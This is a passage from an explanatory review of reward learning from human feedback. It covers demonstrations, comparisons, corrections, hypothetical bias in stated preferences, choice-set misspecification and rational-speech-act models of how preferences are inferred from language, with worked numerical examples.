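Multiplying assumes that, once we know what the gardener wants, we can learn nothing more from the demonstration about whether they will switch the robot off. It also requires a β for each kind of feedback, and a value that is too high does more damage than one that is too low. Suppose a gardener who cares about the flowers blunders through the bed while demonstrating. The learner gives that blunder a probability of 0.12 with β = 1, but only 0.00005 with β = 5. With β = 5, the learner will become almost certain that the gardener doesn't care about flowers.

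### What the paper's own demonstrations show

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 possible weightings of these three considerations. A designer's rough guess at the reward function, which worked well in two training scenes, ruled out many, but some of those left produced bad paths in two test scenes. After one improved path and one comparison, every remaining weighting produced the right path in all four scenes.

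They also let a learner choose between asking for demonstrations and asking for comparisons, in grid worlds with 50 different true reward functions. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. In both studies, the feedback came from a known reward function and contained no mistakes. The studies therefore show that different kinds of feedback can complement each other, but they don't test whether people's choices fit the formula.

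The order of questions seems to depend on that assumption. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the simulated person chose erratically, even with the same β for both. They then asked seven people to give demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and to answer easy comparisons. Estimating each person's β helped the learner with the demonstrations but made little difference with the comparisons. But to estimate β, they had to ask people to act on a reward function the learner already knew. This is easy in a grid world and hard to arrange for someone's actual values.

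Jeon and colleagues' most original suggestion is that a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give, which they call a meta-choice, is also evidence about their preferences. In their test, a simulated person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. When every correction led through lava, the person tended to switch the robot off, and a learner that accounted for the option of correcting it became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person corrected the robot when they could have switched it off, and the learner inferred that reaching the goal was important. Accounting for the meta-choice made the robot behave better in new grids.

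When the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a learner that treated that choice as informative did worse than one that ignored it. Someone who hits the off switch because it's the nearest button would presumably cause the same problem.

### Who decides what the options were?

Almost any behaviour can be written in this form. Even the co-pilot's reflex counts as a choice from a set of one. Once someone has supplied $C$, $\psi$ and β, the formalism specifies how to turn a choice into evidence and combine it with other evidence. But it doesn't specify what $C$, $\psi$ and β should be, and a designer who can set them freely could draw very different conclusions from the same behaviour.

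Even a harmless-looking change to $C$ can alter what the learner infers. Suppose the designer adds nine more ways of asking for noodles, such as "noodles, please", and leaves one way of asking for the park. The woman's preferences and words are the same as before, yet "I want noodles" now raises the learner's belief that she prefers noodles to only 0.63, instead of 0.88. This is because the learner now assumes that a woman who prefers the park has ten ways of asking for noodles by mistake, and that a woman who prefers noodles spreads her requests over ten sentences. The designer could group sentences by meaning, but would then have to decide which ones mean the same thing.

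Even for much simpler behaviour, researchers have made different assumptions about which options a person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues treat switching off a robot as a choice between stopping it now and letting it finish. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person saw the whole planned path and picked the best moment to stop, so pressing the button is also evidence against stopping a second earlier. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, treat a demonstration as a comparison with random behaviour, because that worked better in their simulations than a comparison with other imperfect attempts. That may be sensible engineering, but people giving demonstrations aren't choosing between doing the task properly and acting at random.

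The grounding, meaning what each option is taken to stand for, is just as open to interpretation. Suppose someone is shown a short clip of themselves eating a mint and another that ends as they reach the door of their favourite restaurant, and they prefer the restaurant clip. If each clip stands only for what it shows, the learner will infer that they value reaching the door itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model in which people also count the rewards they expect after the clip ends, so the same choice can mean that they want to eat at the restaurant.

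For sentences and hypothetical choices, most of the difficulty is now in specifying $C$ and $\psi$. The driver in the kitchen who says they would ease off the accelerator on ice gives the learner usable evidence if $\psi$ maps the answer to easing off in the skid they pictured. The designer also has to decide whether the driver considered steering or only the two pedals. Metz and colleagues' simulations included "descriptions", which generally worked best of their six kinds of feedback, but each description was the average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions. The grounding was already done, because the simulated person supplied a number instead of the sentence a real person would give.

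### When the learner has the wrong choice set

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging, although a cheaper, larger bag is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

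To measure the harm from such errors, Freedman and colleagues simulated people giving demonstrations in four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares. Some squares contained lava, each step carried a constant penalty or reward, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. The simulated person always picked the best path in their own choice set, and the learner interpreted that path using a different choice set. For each type of error, Freedman and colleagues generated 24 random cases and measured regret, or how much less reward the learner earned than one that knew the person's real choice set. "Best path" in the table means the best in the two sets combined.

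| Learner's choice set | Was the best path open to the person? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so most mistakes about the choice set didn't change what the learner did. Negative regret means the mistake helped. For example, if a person picks the best path and the learner wrongly believes they turned down several others, the learner becomes more confident in a conclusion that happens to be right.

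The worst error by far is leaving out some of the person's real options while adding better ones they never had. Its mean regret is larger than the value of reaching the goal, although a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of that mean. In one illustration, the person has only two routes, both long and through lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set contains that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route the person rejected. The person therefore appears to have chosen the worst route, and the learner infers that they prefer long routes and lava.

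Random choice sets aren't very realistic, so Freedman and colleagues also tested an error that people might plausibly cause. Their simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as the word "goal" suggests to most of us. The learner's assumed choice set also included a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The learner therefore inferred a badly wrong reward function, with a regret of 0.67.

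Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a large choice set, since that makes the worst error less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider a beginner who is teaching a robot to carry a cup and can't keep it upright. If the learner assumes the beginner could have held the cup level, it will conclude they wanted to spill the drink. The learner should therefore underestimate what people can demonstrate.

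The table suggests how both could be right. Adding options did no harm on average when the person could show the best path, but it made results worse by 0.228 when they couldn't, as beginners can't. Leaving options out made results worse by only 0.04. These differences are small for 24 cases each, so they only weakly support underestimating beginners. A small set also makes it more likely that a person will sometimes do something outside it, which lets the learner detect that the set is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. But a designer who doesn't know what someone can do may also leave out the wrong options and make the most harmful error in the table.

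### Choices made for other reasons

The formalism also assumes that people choose options to get the reward the learner is trying to infer. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) examines cases where they don't. For example, a teacher may pick a demonstration because it is instructive, even if it isn't the best way to do the task. The formalism's assumption still holds up fairly well in this case. Milli proves that it is more robust than assuming everyone is teaching, and experiments with human data supported the result.

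Temptation is a more serious problem. Someone might prefer to have no biscuits in the house but eat them whenever there are some. Milli shows that a learner that treats every choice from the cupboard as rational can't learn that the person would prefer a cupboard without biscuits. It can learn this by asking the person to compare whole cupboards in advance, if they foresee their own weakness. But the designer has to know about temptation to think of offering that choice.

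Milli gave up on modelling each behaviour on Twitter as a reward-rational choice. Users press "favourite" to show that they like a tweet, to bookmark it, or to end a conversation. Milli relied on one clear signal, the "See less often" button, and used data from millions of users to estimate how other behaviours relate to whether a user values a tweet. A model that treated all the behaviours as independent given whether the user values the tweet, as the product rule does, failed badly. For most behaviours, including clicks, it estimated a zero probability that the user valued the tweet.

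In a more detailed model, a click still lowered the probability that the user valued the tweet, from 0.50 to 0.32. Milli then noticed that people often open a tweet before deciding that they want to see less like it. Once the model included this habit, a click raised the probability to 0.65. There was no independent record of what users valued, so Milli had to judge the result partly by whether it made sense.

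## What do people reveal when they are not demonstrating the task?

### Judging recorded behaviour

Most people can't land a helicopter, but they can often tell which of two landings was better. Showing them two landings to compare normally requires an accurate simulator or a real helicopter. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, avoided this requirement by replaying snippets from existing recordings of a machine's behaviour, whatever it was doing at the time.

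Their method trains several neural networks to predict the person's answers with the Bradley–Terry model, starting each from different random values. The networks' predictions tend to agree on pairs of snippets where the earlier answers already show which one the person prefers, and to differ on the rest. If a fraction $p$ of the networks predicts that the person will prefer the first snippet in a pair, the pair's score is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the networks split evenly. The method selects the pair with the highest score for the person to compare next. After the last question, an algorithm uses the recordings to find a policy with a high predicted reward, without trying anything out in the environment.

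In one test, the recordings showed a ball travelling between random points in a small maze for a million steps. After 15 comparisons, the learned policy reached a chosen target almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100, the method scored 93.5 after five rounds of questions, compared with 78.2 when the questions were about random pairs. Random pairs did better in a traffic-merging task, scoring 110 to the method's 89. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

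One of the researchers also compared recordings of a ball in an open space, preferring whatever looked most like an anticlockwise orbit. The ball learned to circle anticlockwise, though it had never done so in the recordings. People can use comparisons to ask for behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

In the main tests, a program answered the questions by consulting the true reward. Shin and colleagues also found that many standard benchmarks are poor tests of reward learning. In 12 of 17 tasks, replacing the true reward with zero or a constant reduced performance by less than a quarter, because the algorithms largely copied the recorded behaviour. A good score on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anyone's preferences.

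Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, used comparisons that real people had made, and showed that a learner can do without a separate reward network. Rearranging the usual formula for an action's value gives the reward:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Hejna and Sadigh's method learns $Q$ directly and adjusts it until the rewards it implies fit the comparisons people made. It also penalises large rewards, because comparisons show only differences in reward and the implied rewards could otherwise keep rising. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty in a hopping task, the score fell from 74 to 10.

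They compared this with their own version of the usual approach on eight simulated tasks. The new method scored higher on two, came within three points on four, and scored 9 and 28 points lower on the other two. It had 20% fewer parameters and its results varied less between runs, but training was sometimes unstable because the implied reward changes along with the policy. The new method saves computation, but the comparisons contain the same information as they do in the usual approach.

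### Learning from failures

A comparison between two mediocre attempts shows neither how to do a task well nor how badly it can go wrong. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, put good demonstrations, the machine's own attempts and failures into a single ranking. They treat each attempt as a choice from a set containing that attempt and everything ranked below it:

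$$P(\text{ranking} \mid R) = \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_i)} + \sum_{k \text{ below } i} e^{\beta R(\xi_k)}}$$

Suppose a cook shows a robot how to carry soup by walking slowly. The robot then tries it faster and spills a little, and a third, even faster attempt spills everything. The three attempts are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a cook who cares about the soup, and 0, 1 and 2 to one who cares only about speed. With β = 1, the probability that the cook ranks the slowest attempt best and the fastest worst is 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49 if the cook cares about the soup, and 0.09 × 0.27 ≈ 0.02 if the cook cares only about speed. This ranking raises the learner's belief that the cook cares about the soup from 0.50 to 0.95, compared with only 0.73 if the third attempt is left out.

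Brown and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs of each. Given good demonstrations and comparisons, it beat both an established method for combining them and the common practice of training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. On a task where a two-legged figure has to run, it scored 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the best alternative.

The case for including failures is weaker. Brown and colleagues kept the total amount of feedback roughly constant, so adding failures meant giving fewer good demonstrations:

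| Task | Good demonstrations only | Good demonstrations and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Running figure | 5,020 | 2,870 |
| Walking beside a cliff | 580 | 883 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −34 | −169 |
| Four-legged walker | 3,000 | 754 |

Demonstrations of failure improved the average score only beside the cliff, and that difference could be noise. But the averages exclude runs with disastrous scores. There were three of these among the 16 runs that used only good demonstrations, and none among the runs that included failures. Demonstrating failures may be most useful where a single mistake has severe consequences, though three runs are too few to establish this.

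The failures in these tests also weren't much like human ones. Brown and colleagues produced them by training an agent to earn as little reward as possible, whereas people who fail were usually trying to succeed. A waiter who drops a tray at the last table has done nearly everything right. If the learner ranks the waiter's whole attempt below the flailing of an untrained robot, it treats the careful walk across the room as evidence against walking carefully. A learner that labels the woman's trip to the locked park as a failure may infer that she dislikes the park. To use a human failure properly, the learner needs information about what the person was attempting and which part went wrong.

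### Pushing the robot and taking the wheel

People often step in before an attempt fails. Many robot arms treat a push as a disturbance, so they give way and then return to the original path, and the person has to push again next time. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence that the arm had the wrong reward function. Their robot works out the path that the push implies and compares its feature totals, $\Phi$, with those of the path it had planned:

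$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\text{corrected path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\bigr)$$

Here $w$ is the list of feature weights, and α sets how far one push can move them. Ten people tried the method on three tasks: getting the arm to hold a cup upright, keep it close to the table, or avoid carrying it over a laptop. They pushed with less force and for less time than with an arm that merely gave way when pushed.

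However, it is hard to push an arm in a way that changes only one feature of its path. Suppose the planned path spends 4 seconds over the laptop at an average height of 20 cm. Someone shoves the arm sideways and accidentally lifts it, so the corrected path spends no time over the laptop but has an average height of 30 cm. With α = 0.5 and height measured in units of 10 cm, the weight on time over the laptop falls by 2, as the person wanted, but the weight on height rises by 0.5, so the arm will now carry cups higher than anyone asked. In later work, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot learn about one feature per push, which reduces this problem but means that someone who wants two changes has to push twice.

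Switching a robot off or seizing the steering wheel shows that something was bad enough to stop. Ten minutes without an intervention before that may also show that the car was driving acceptably, but only if the driver was watching. A car doing 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in the second a driver might take to react, so a learner that assigns the fault to the moment of the intervention will pick the wrong stretch of road.

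Brown and colleagues' ranking can include a person switching the robot off, by placing the path that stops above the one the robot had planned. It can't include a person pushing the robot, because the method ranks only recorded behaviour and nobody has recorded the path the person was pushing towards. The robot has to guess that path, and it can guess wrong even when the person knows exactly what they want.

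### Watching somebody learn

The standard observation model assumes that a person's policy stays the same, but people get better at tasks as they practise. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that people's early attempts can be more informative than expert ones, because they show how a person reacts to results.

In the simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana, but with probability ε the machine gives the other fruit. When ε = 0.5, both buttons are equally likely to give either fruit. People who know this have no reason to prefer a button, so an observer can't learn from their choices which fruit they like. Beginners' choices are informative because they wrongly think the button matters. Suppose a beginner presses the left button, gets a banana and presses the left button again. If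 getting a fruit they like raises their estimate of the button's value by 0.5, and getting one they dislike lowers it by 0.5, then with β = 2 they press the same button again with probability 0.73 if they like bananas and 0.27 if they don't. The second press therefore raises the observer's belief that they like bananas from 0.50 to 0.73.

To use this in longer tasks, the observer calculates what the demonstrator would have learned from every attempt so far under each candidate reward function, and predicts the next attempt from that. Giles and Chan tested the method in 150 runs on a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate reward functions. Demonstrators who were still learning could reveal more than experienced ones when both chose erratically (β = 2), but the experienced demonstrators revealed more when both chose reliably (β = 10).

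Another test used four reward functions under which an experienced demonstrator would behave identically, so an observer could not tell them apart however long it watched one. After watching 500 attempts by a demonstrator who was still learning, with β = 5, the observer was almost certain which of the four was correct.

But the observer has to know that the person is learning. When it treated a learning demonstrator as an expert, the probability it gave the true reward function on the 5-by-5 grid was barely above the initial 4% after 181 attempts. Smaller errors in its assumptions did less harm. Giles and Chan varied a parameter that controls how much a result changes the demonstrator's opinion of earlier actions. When the parameter's true value was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

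All these demonstrators were simulations that began with no opinions and followed one of three simple learning rules. Real beginners read the instructions, remember similar machines and form theories about what went wrong. Until someone tests the method on real beginners, the common approach of letting people practise before recording anything is safer, and Giles and Chan's results also support it. This approach discards the early attempts, but an observer with a poor model of human learning might get little from them anyway.

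### The state in which people leave a room

The untrodden carpet in the previous section comes from a method that needs no record of anyone's behaviour. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. Their method infers a reward function from a single state $s_0$ by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to it:

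$$P(s_0 \mid R) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid R)$$

Suppose a vase stands on the shortest route across a room. Someone who doesn't care about it has a 50% chance of breaking it on each crossing, and someone who does care has a 2% chance. If an observer initially thinks the person is equally likely to care or not, finding the vase intact after one crossing raises the observer's probability that the person cares from 0.50 to 0.66. If the vase is still intact after ten crossings, that probability rises above 0.99, because the vase would survive all ten with probability 0.82 if the person cared and 0.001 if they didn't.

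Shah and colleagues built five small simulated rooms in which the robot's instructions left something out. When the robot was told only to reach a door, it avoided a vase in one room and a toy train in another. In a third room it had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket, inferred that someone wanted apples picked, and picked more. In a fourth it found a train running and one of two batteries gone, and it put the remaining battery in the train before the power ran out. Two other methods, which penalise a robot for changing its surroundings or for making states harder to reach, couldn't do the apple task. They also let the train stop unless their instructions included keeping it running.

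In the last room, the robot broke the vase because it stood far from any route the person would have taken. An intact vase is no evidence that the person cared about it if they had no reason to walk near it. The robot did better when it did not know where the person had started, because it then considered routes that passed the vase.

The robot's inferences also depend on how long it thinks the person has been there. If it overestimates that time, the intact vase becomes stronger evidence about the person's preferences, because it seems to have survived for longer. But if the robot believes someone had 100 time steps to pick apples and sees only two in the basket, it will infer that they don't much want apples. Even in the battery room, the robot inferred both that the person wanted the train to run and that they disliked batteries, because the two preferences explain the missing battery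 almost equally well.

These rooms had hand-written features and known transition probabilities, and a real kitchen has neither. The method also assumes that what people like about a place is there because they arranged it. Shah and colleagues give oxygen as a counterexample. People want it in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the method would not infer that they want it. In a house, it seems just as likely that the method would mistake a side effect for a preference. A robot that arrives halfway through the cooking could conclude that the owner likes onion skins on the floor.

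### The same person in different circumstances

A commuter takes the train on 88% of days and the bus on the rest. The train stops beside a bakery and the bus doesn't. With β = 1, the log odds of choosing the train equal the difference in value, so the train and the bakery together are worth 2 more than the bus. We can't tell from her choices how much of that comes from the train and how much from the bakery.

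Then the bakery moves next to the bus stop, and she takes the train on only 27% of days, which implies a difference of −1. If the train itself is worth $t$ more than the bus and the bakery is worth $b$, then $t + b = 2$ and $t - b = -1$. The train is therefore worth 0.5 more than the bus, and the bakery is worth 1.5.

Rawat and Rust give the general form of the ambiguity. For any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

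$$R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

predicts exactly the same behaviour as $R$, provided that the transition probabilities $T$ stay the same. The extra terms move reward from a place to the actions that lead there, for example from the bakery to boarding the train. When the bakery moves, boarding the train no longer leads to it, and the two reward functions predict different things. In Rawat and Rust's example, a self-driving car that has learned such a mixture of human preferences and city traffic drives well in the city and may fail in the countryside.

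Observing the same person in two environments helps identify their reward function because a single function has to explain their behaviour in both. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that, if the transition probabilities differ enough between the two environments, this behaviour determines the reward function except for an added constant.

A learner can sometimes predict behaviour in a new situation with less than that. Suppose another town also has a train that stops beside a bakery and a bus that doesn't. The commuter's choice there depends only on $t + b$, which the learner knew before the bakery moved, even though many pairs of $t$ and $b$ would fit. To predict her choice in a town without bakeries, the learner needs $t$ on its own. Rolland and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust also cite, proved more generally that if the transition matrices of the observed environments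 are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), what the learner infers will transfer to new environments even if it hasn't fully identified the reward function.

With limited data, the environments have to be very different. Suppose the bakery had stayed where it was, but the train had started skipping that stop on one day in ten. The new difference in value would be $t + 0.9b = 1.85$. If the learner's estimate of this difference were off by 0.1, the learner would put the bakery's value at 0.5 or 2.5 instead of 1.5. After the bakery's move, the same error would have changed the bakery's estimated value by only 0.05. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, according to Rawat and Rust, showed that linear independence is not enough with finite data, and that the error depends on how far apart the environments are.

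An experiment by Fu and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, shows how much this can matter. Two methods learned to make a simulated four-legged ant walk, and then the researchers disabled two of its legs. One method had learned a score for telling the expert's movements from its own, and with that score the ant failed completely. The other had split its score into a reward and a part that plays the role of $h$. With only the reward, the ant learned a new way to crawl. The guarantee behind this split requires that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the reward depends only on the state, so it doesn't cover people who like doing something for its own sake.

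This inference assumes that the person's preferences stay the same when their circumstances change. If the commuter had also grown tired of the train in the week the bakery moved, the estimate of the bakery's value would have wrongly included that change. As encouraging field evidence, Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a model to families in the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

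Often, though, the circumstances hardly vary. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records contain little direct evidence of what people would buy if the taxes were lower. Economists can estimate this with a model of car buyers, as Gillingham and colleagues did, or they can ask people.

### What people say they would do

Economists call people's actual choices *revealed preferences* and their answers about imaginary choices *stated preferences*. They have measured the difference for decades, usually by asking some people what they would pay for something and having others pay real money. *Hypothetical bias* is the amount by which the imaginary payments exceed the real ones.

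Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 such comparisons from 28 studies, each of which asked for both kinds of payment in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, but a few very large ratios raised the mean to about 2.6. The median better describes a typical study, and a 35% error is tolerable for many purposes. But because some ratios are much larger, a learner can't correct every answer by dividing it by 1.35. An earlier meta-analysis by List and Gallet (2001), *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, found that people overstated their payments by a factor of about 3 on average, and by less for private goods than for public ones.

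Hypothetical bias differs from the error in the earlier example of the driver on an icy road, where each answer had some probability of being wrong in either direction. Hypothetical bias mostly runs one way, so asking more people makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Survey designers try to reduce it by warning people about it beforehand, or by counting a "yes" only from those who say they are certain. Neither method works reliably across goods and groups of people.

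Another approach is to combine the two kinds of data. Real choices have consequences, but prices and qualities often move together, so it is hard to tell which one people were responding to. A survey can vary each separately. Economists therefore fit one set of preferences to both sources, but give each source its own β to allow for different amounts of noise. Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams (1994), in *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities*, did this for people choosing where to go for outdoor recreation in Alberta. With noise accounted for, the stated and actual choices were consistent with similar underlying preferences.

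However, a different β can't correct every kind of bias. Suppose a survey suggests that drivers value saving ten minutes at 2.0 and each dollar of toll at −0.5. A \$3 road that saves ten minutes is then worth 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 more than the free road, so with β = 1, 62% of drivers should take it. In practice, 56% do, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.25 if β is still 1. Perhaps the survey answers were accurate, but drivers' real choices are noisier, with β = 0.5. Or perhaps drivers understated how much they mind paying, and each real dollar counts for −0.58.

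The two explanations fit the survey answers and the choices drivers made on the road equally well, but they predict different responses to a \$5 toll. If the real choices are just noisier, 44% of drivers will pay it, and if the survey understated how much drivers mind paying each dollar, only 29% will. Charging \$5 for a week would show which explanation is right in a way that asking more drivers the same questions would not.

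## How is a preference inferred from what a person says?

Survey designers write the possible answers in advance, so they know what each one means. But people mostly talk about what they want in their own words, while trying to get something done. When a traveller tells a booking system "I'd like the JetBlue flight", the system can match the sentence to one of the flights on offer and book it. Researchers call this *instruction following*. The system will need a new instruction for the next trip because it hasn't learned why the traveller wanted that flight.

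The system could also treat the flight as a demonstration and apply IRL to it, as earlier researchers did with commands. That approach uses the sentence only to identify the flight. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) argues that the wording is evidence too. A traveller who says "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive flight" reveals which feature matters to them. To use this evidence, a learner needs a model of how people choose their words.

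### The rational speech acts model

Researchers usually infer preferences from speech with the *rational speech acts* (RSA) model, which cognitive scientists developed to explain how listeners understand more than the literal meaning of a sentence. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) bases the model on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that talking is a form of rational behaviour. In RSA, a listener works out what a helpful speaker must have meant, assuming the speaker chose their words by imagining a listener who takes everything literally. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) still counts RSA among the most prominent models that separate literal meaning from what listeners infer.

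*The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) works through the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies". There are four cookies, and the listener initially thinks Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number from zero to four. The speaker can say "none", "some" or "all".

The *literal listener* rules out whatever would make the sentence $u$ false:

$$P_{\text{lit}}(w \mid u) \propto \text{true}(u, w)\, P(w)$$

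Here $w$ is a possible state of the world, and $\text{true}(u,w)$ is 1 if the sentence $u$ is true in that state and 0 otherwise. In logic, "some" is true even if Alex ate all four cookies, so the literal listener gives a probability of 0.25 to each of one, two, three and four cookies.

The *speaker* prefers sentences that would lead the literal listener to the truth and that take little effort:

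$$P_S(u \mid w) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,[\log P_{\text{lit}}(w \mid u) - \text{cost}(u)]\bigr)$$

The speaker chooses what to say by the same Boltzmann formula, with sentences as the options. If Alex ate all four cookies, "all" would make the literal listener certain that he did, while "some" would lead the listener to give it a probability of only 0.25. With β = 1 and equal effort for both sentences, the speaker says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2.

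The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

$$P_L(w \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid w)\, P(w)$$

If Alex ate one, two or three cookies, "some" was the only true option, so the speaker was certain to use it. If Alex ate four, the speaker would have used it only 20% of the time. On hearing "some", the pragmatic listener gives a probability of 0.2/3.2, or about 0.06, to Alex having eaten four. The listener infers "not all" because the speaker didn't say "all".

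An RSA speaker is trying to change what somebody believes, whereas the guest in the earlier example asked for tea to get a drink. The model can therefore also cover remarks that ask for nothing, such as a complaint that yesterday's tea was stewed. To learn preferences from such remarks, the learner infers the speaker's reward function instead of the number of cookies.

RSA has good experimental support as a model of listeners. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank describe, participants divided \$100 in bets among the things a speaker might have meant, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with their average bets. RSA has weaker support as a model of speakers. Goodman and Frank acknowledge that real speakers are often egocentric, make errors and give unnecessary detail, and most later experiments tested only listeners. A theory of how people interpret sentences can succeed even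 if listeners are too optimistic about speakers, but inferring someone's preferences correctly depends on how people actually talk.

### What the word "JetBlue" adds

Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the cheapest of the three. The learner considers two hypotheses equally likely, that the traveller cares about the carrier and that the traveller cares about the price. Both predict the same booking, so observing it leaves the probability of each at 0.5.

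The traveller could have asked for "the JetBlue one" or "the cheap one". If people who care about the carrier say "JetBlue" 80% of the time, and people who care about the price say it 20% of the time, then

$$P(\text{carrier} \mid \text{“JetBlue”}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

RSA gives one account of where the 80% and 20% might come from. Suppose a literal listener would assign a probability of 2/3 to the traveller caring about the feature they named and 1/3 to their caring about the other. With β = 2 and equal effort for either statement, the speaker's formula squares these probabilities to get 4/9 and 1/9, a ratio of 80 to 20.

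Next month, when the JetBlue flight costs \$90 more than its rival, a learner that saw only the booking won't know which to offer, but one that heard the traveller say "JetBlue" will have a reason to suggest that flight. If the traveller says "JetBlue" on another trip where it is also the cheapest, the belief rises to 0.94.

The same word would be weaker evidence if the traveller needed it to identify the flight. The system might list the options by airline, without prices. A traveller who has already looked up the prices may then say "JetBlue" 70% of the time just to be understood, even if they care only about price. In that case, hearing the word would raise the learner's belief that the traveller cares about the carrier to only 0.53.

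### Learning from praise, complaints and advice

Later work on inferring reward functions in this way builds on three studies from 2021 and 2022. The earliest, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, first collected examples of people teaching each other, in order to develop a method that could handle whatever people chose to say. It didn't use RSA.

In one experiment, 208 online participants played a game in 104 pairs. One person, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a field and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The other, the teacher, could see what the shapes were worth and then sent chat messages about how the learner had done. Each pair played ten rounds. Teachers evaluated the learner's performance in 63% of the rounds ("Keep it up excellent"), described the shapes in 34% ("I think Yellow is bad") and commented on particular actions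 in 6% ("Top left would have been better"). They tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise or criticism as the learner improved.

The researchers' method converts each message into a score for its tone and a list $f$ of the features it refers to. It then fits feature weights $w$, which represent the teacher's preferences, by linear regression:

$$\text{tone} = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

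For "Good job", $f$ counts the shapes the robot has just collected. For the remark about the top left, it counts the shapes in that corner, and for the remark about yellow, it contains only yellow. If the robot has collected a pink square and a blue triangle, "Good job" raises the weights of both, but the person may have liked only one of them, and a description can identify which.

The "pragmatic" version of this learner also counts a phrase with no obvious tone, such as "pink circles", as praise, and gradually lowers the weights of features that the teacher doesn't mention. The researchers wrote both rules by hand instead of deriving them from a model of the speaker. They also trained a neural network to predict the values of the shapes directly from the human pairs' messages and moves.

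Another 148 people then each taught one of these three learners live. The literal version averaged 34.7% of the best possible score and the neural network 35.0%. The pragmatic version reached 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of the human learners in the original pairs. Unlike the human learners, the artificial ones weren't shown their scores after each level, so the pragmatic learner came close with less information. But the human average isn't an upper limit, since it includes learners who ignored their teachers and teachers who misunderstood the game.

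In a separate test, the researchers gave the learners one kind of message at a time and scored them on 100 new levels. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with evaluations and 31.7% with comments on particular actions. Descriptions were the most useful, although teachers sent them only about half as often as evaluations.

### Booking flights for somebody else

Lin and colleagues tested a model much closer to the JetBlue example. They paired online workers as customers and assistants in a game called FlightPref. Each customer received a random set of preferences over eight features, including the carrier, the price and the number of stops. In each round, both players saw three flights, and the assistant could either book one or ask the customer to describe the right one. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking took away 20, so customers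 had a reason to say things that would also help with later bookings. The workers wrote 2,568 messages in 813 games.

Some customers just pointed to a flight ("i like the flight that is \$64"), which helps with the present booking but says little about the next one. Others tried to describe all their preferences at once, and many did something in between. The model therefore assumes that people choose their words for two reasons:

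$$P(u \mid R) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid R) + (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid R)$$

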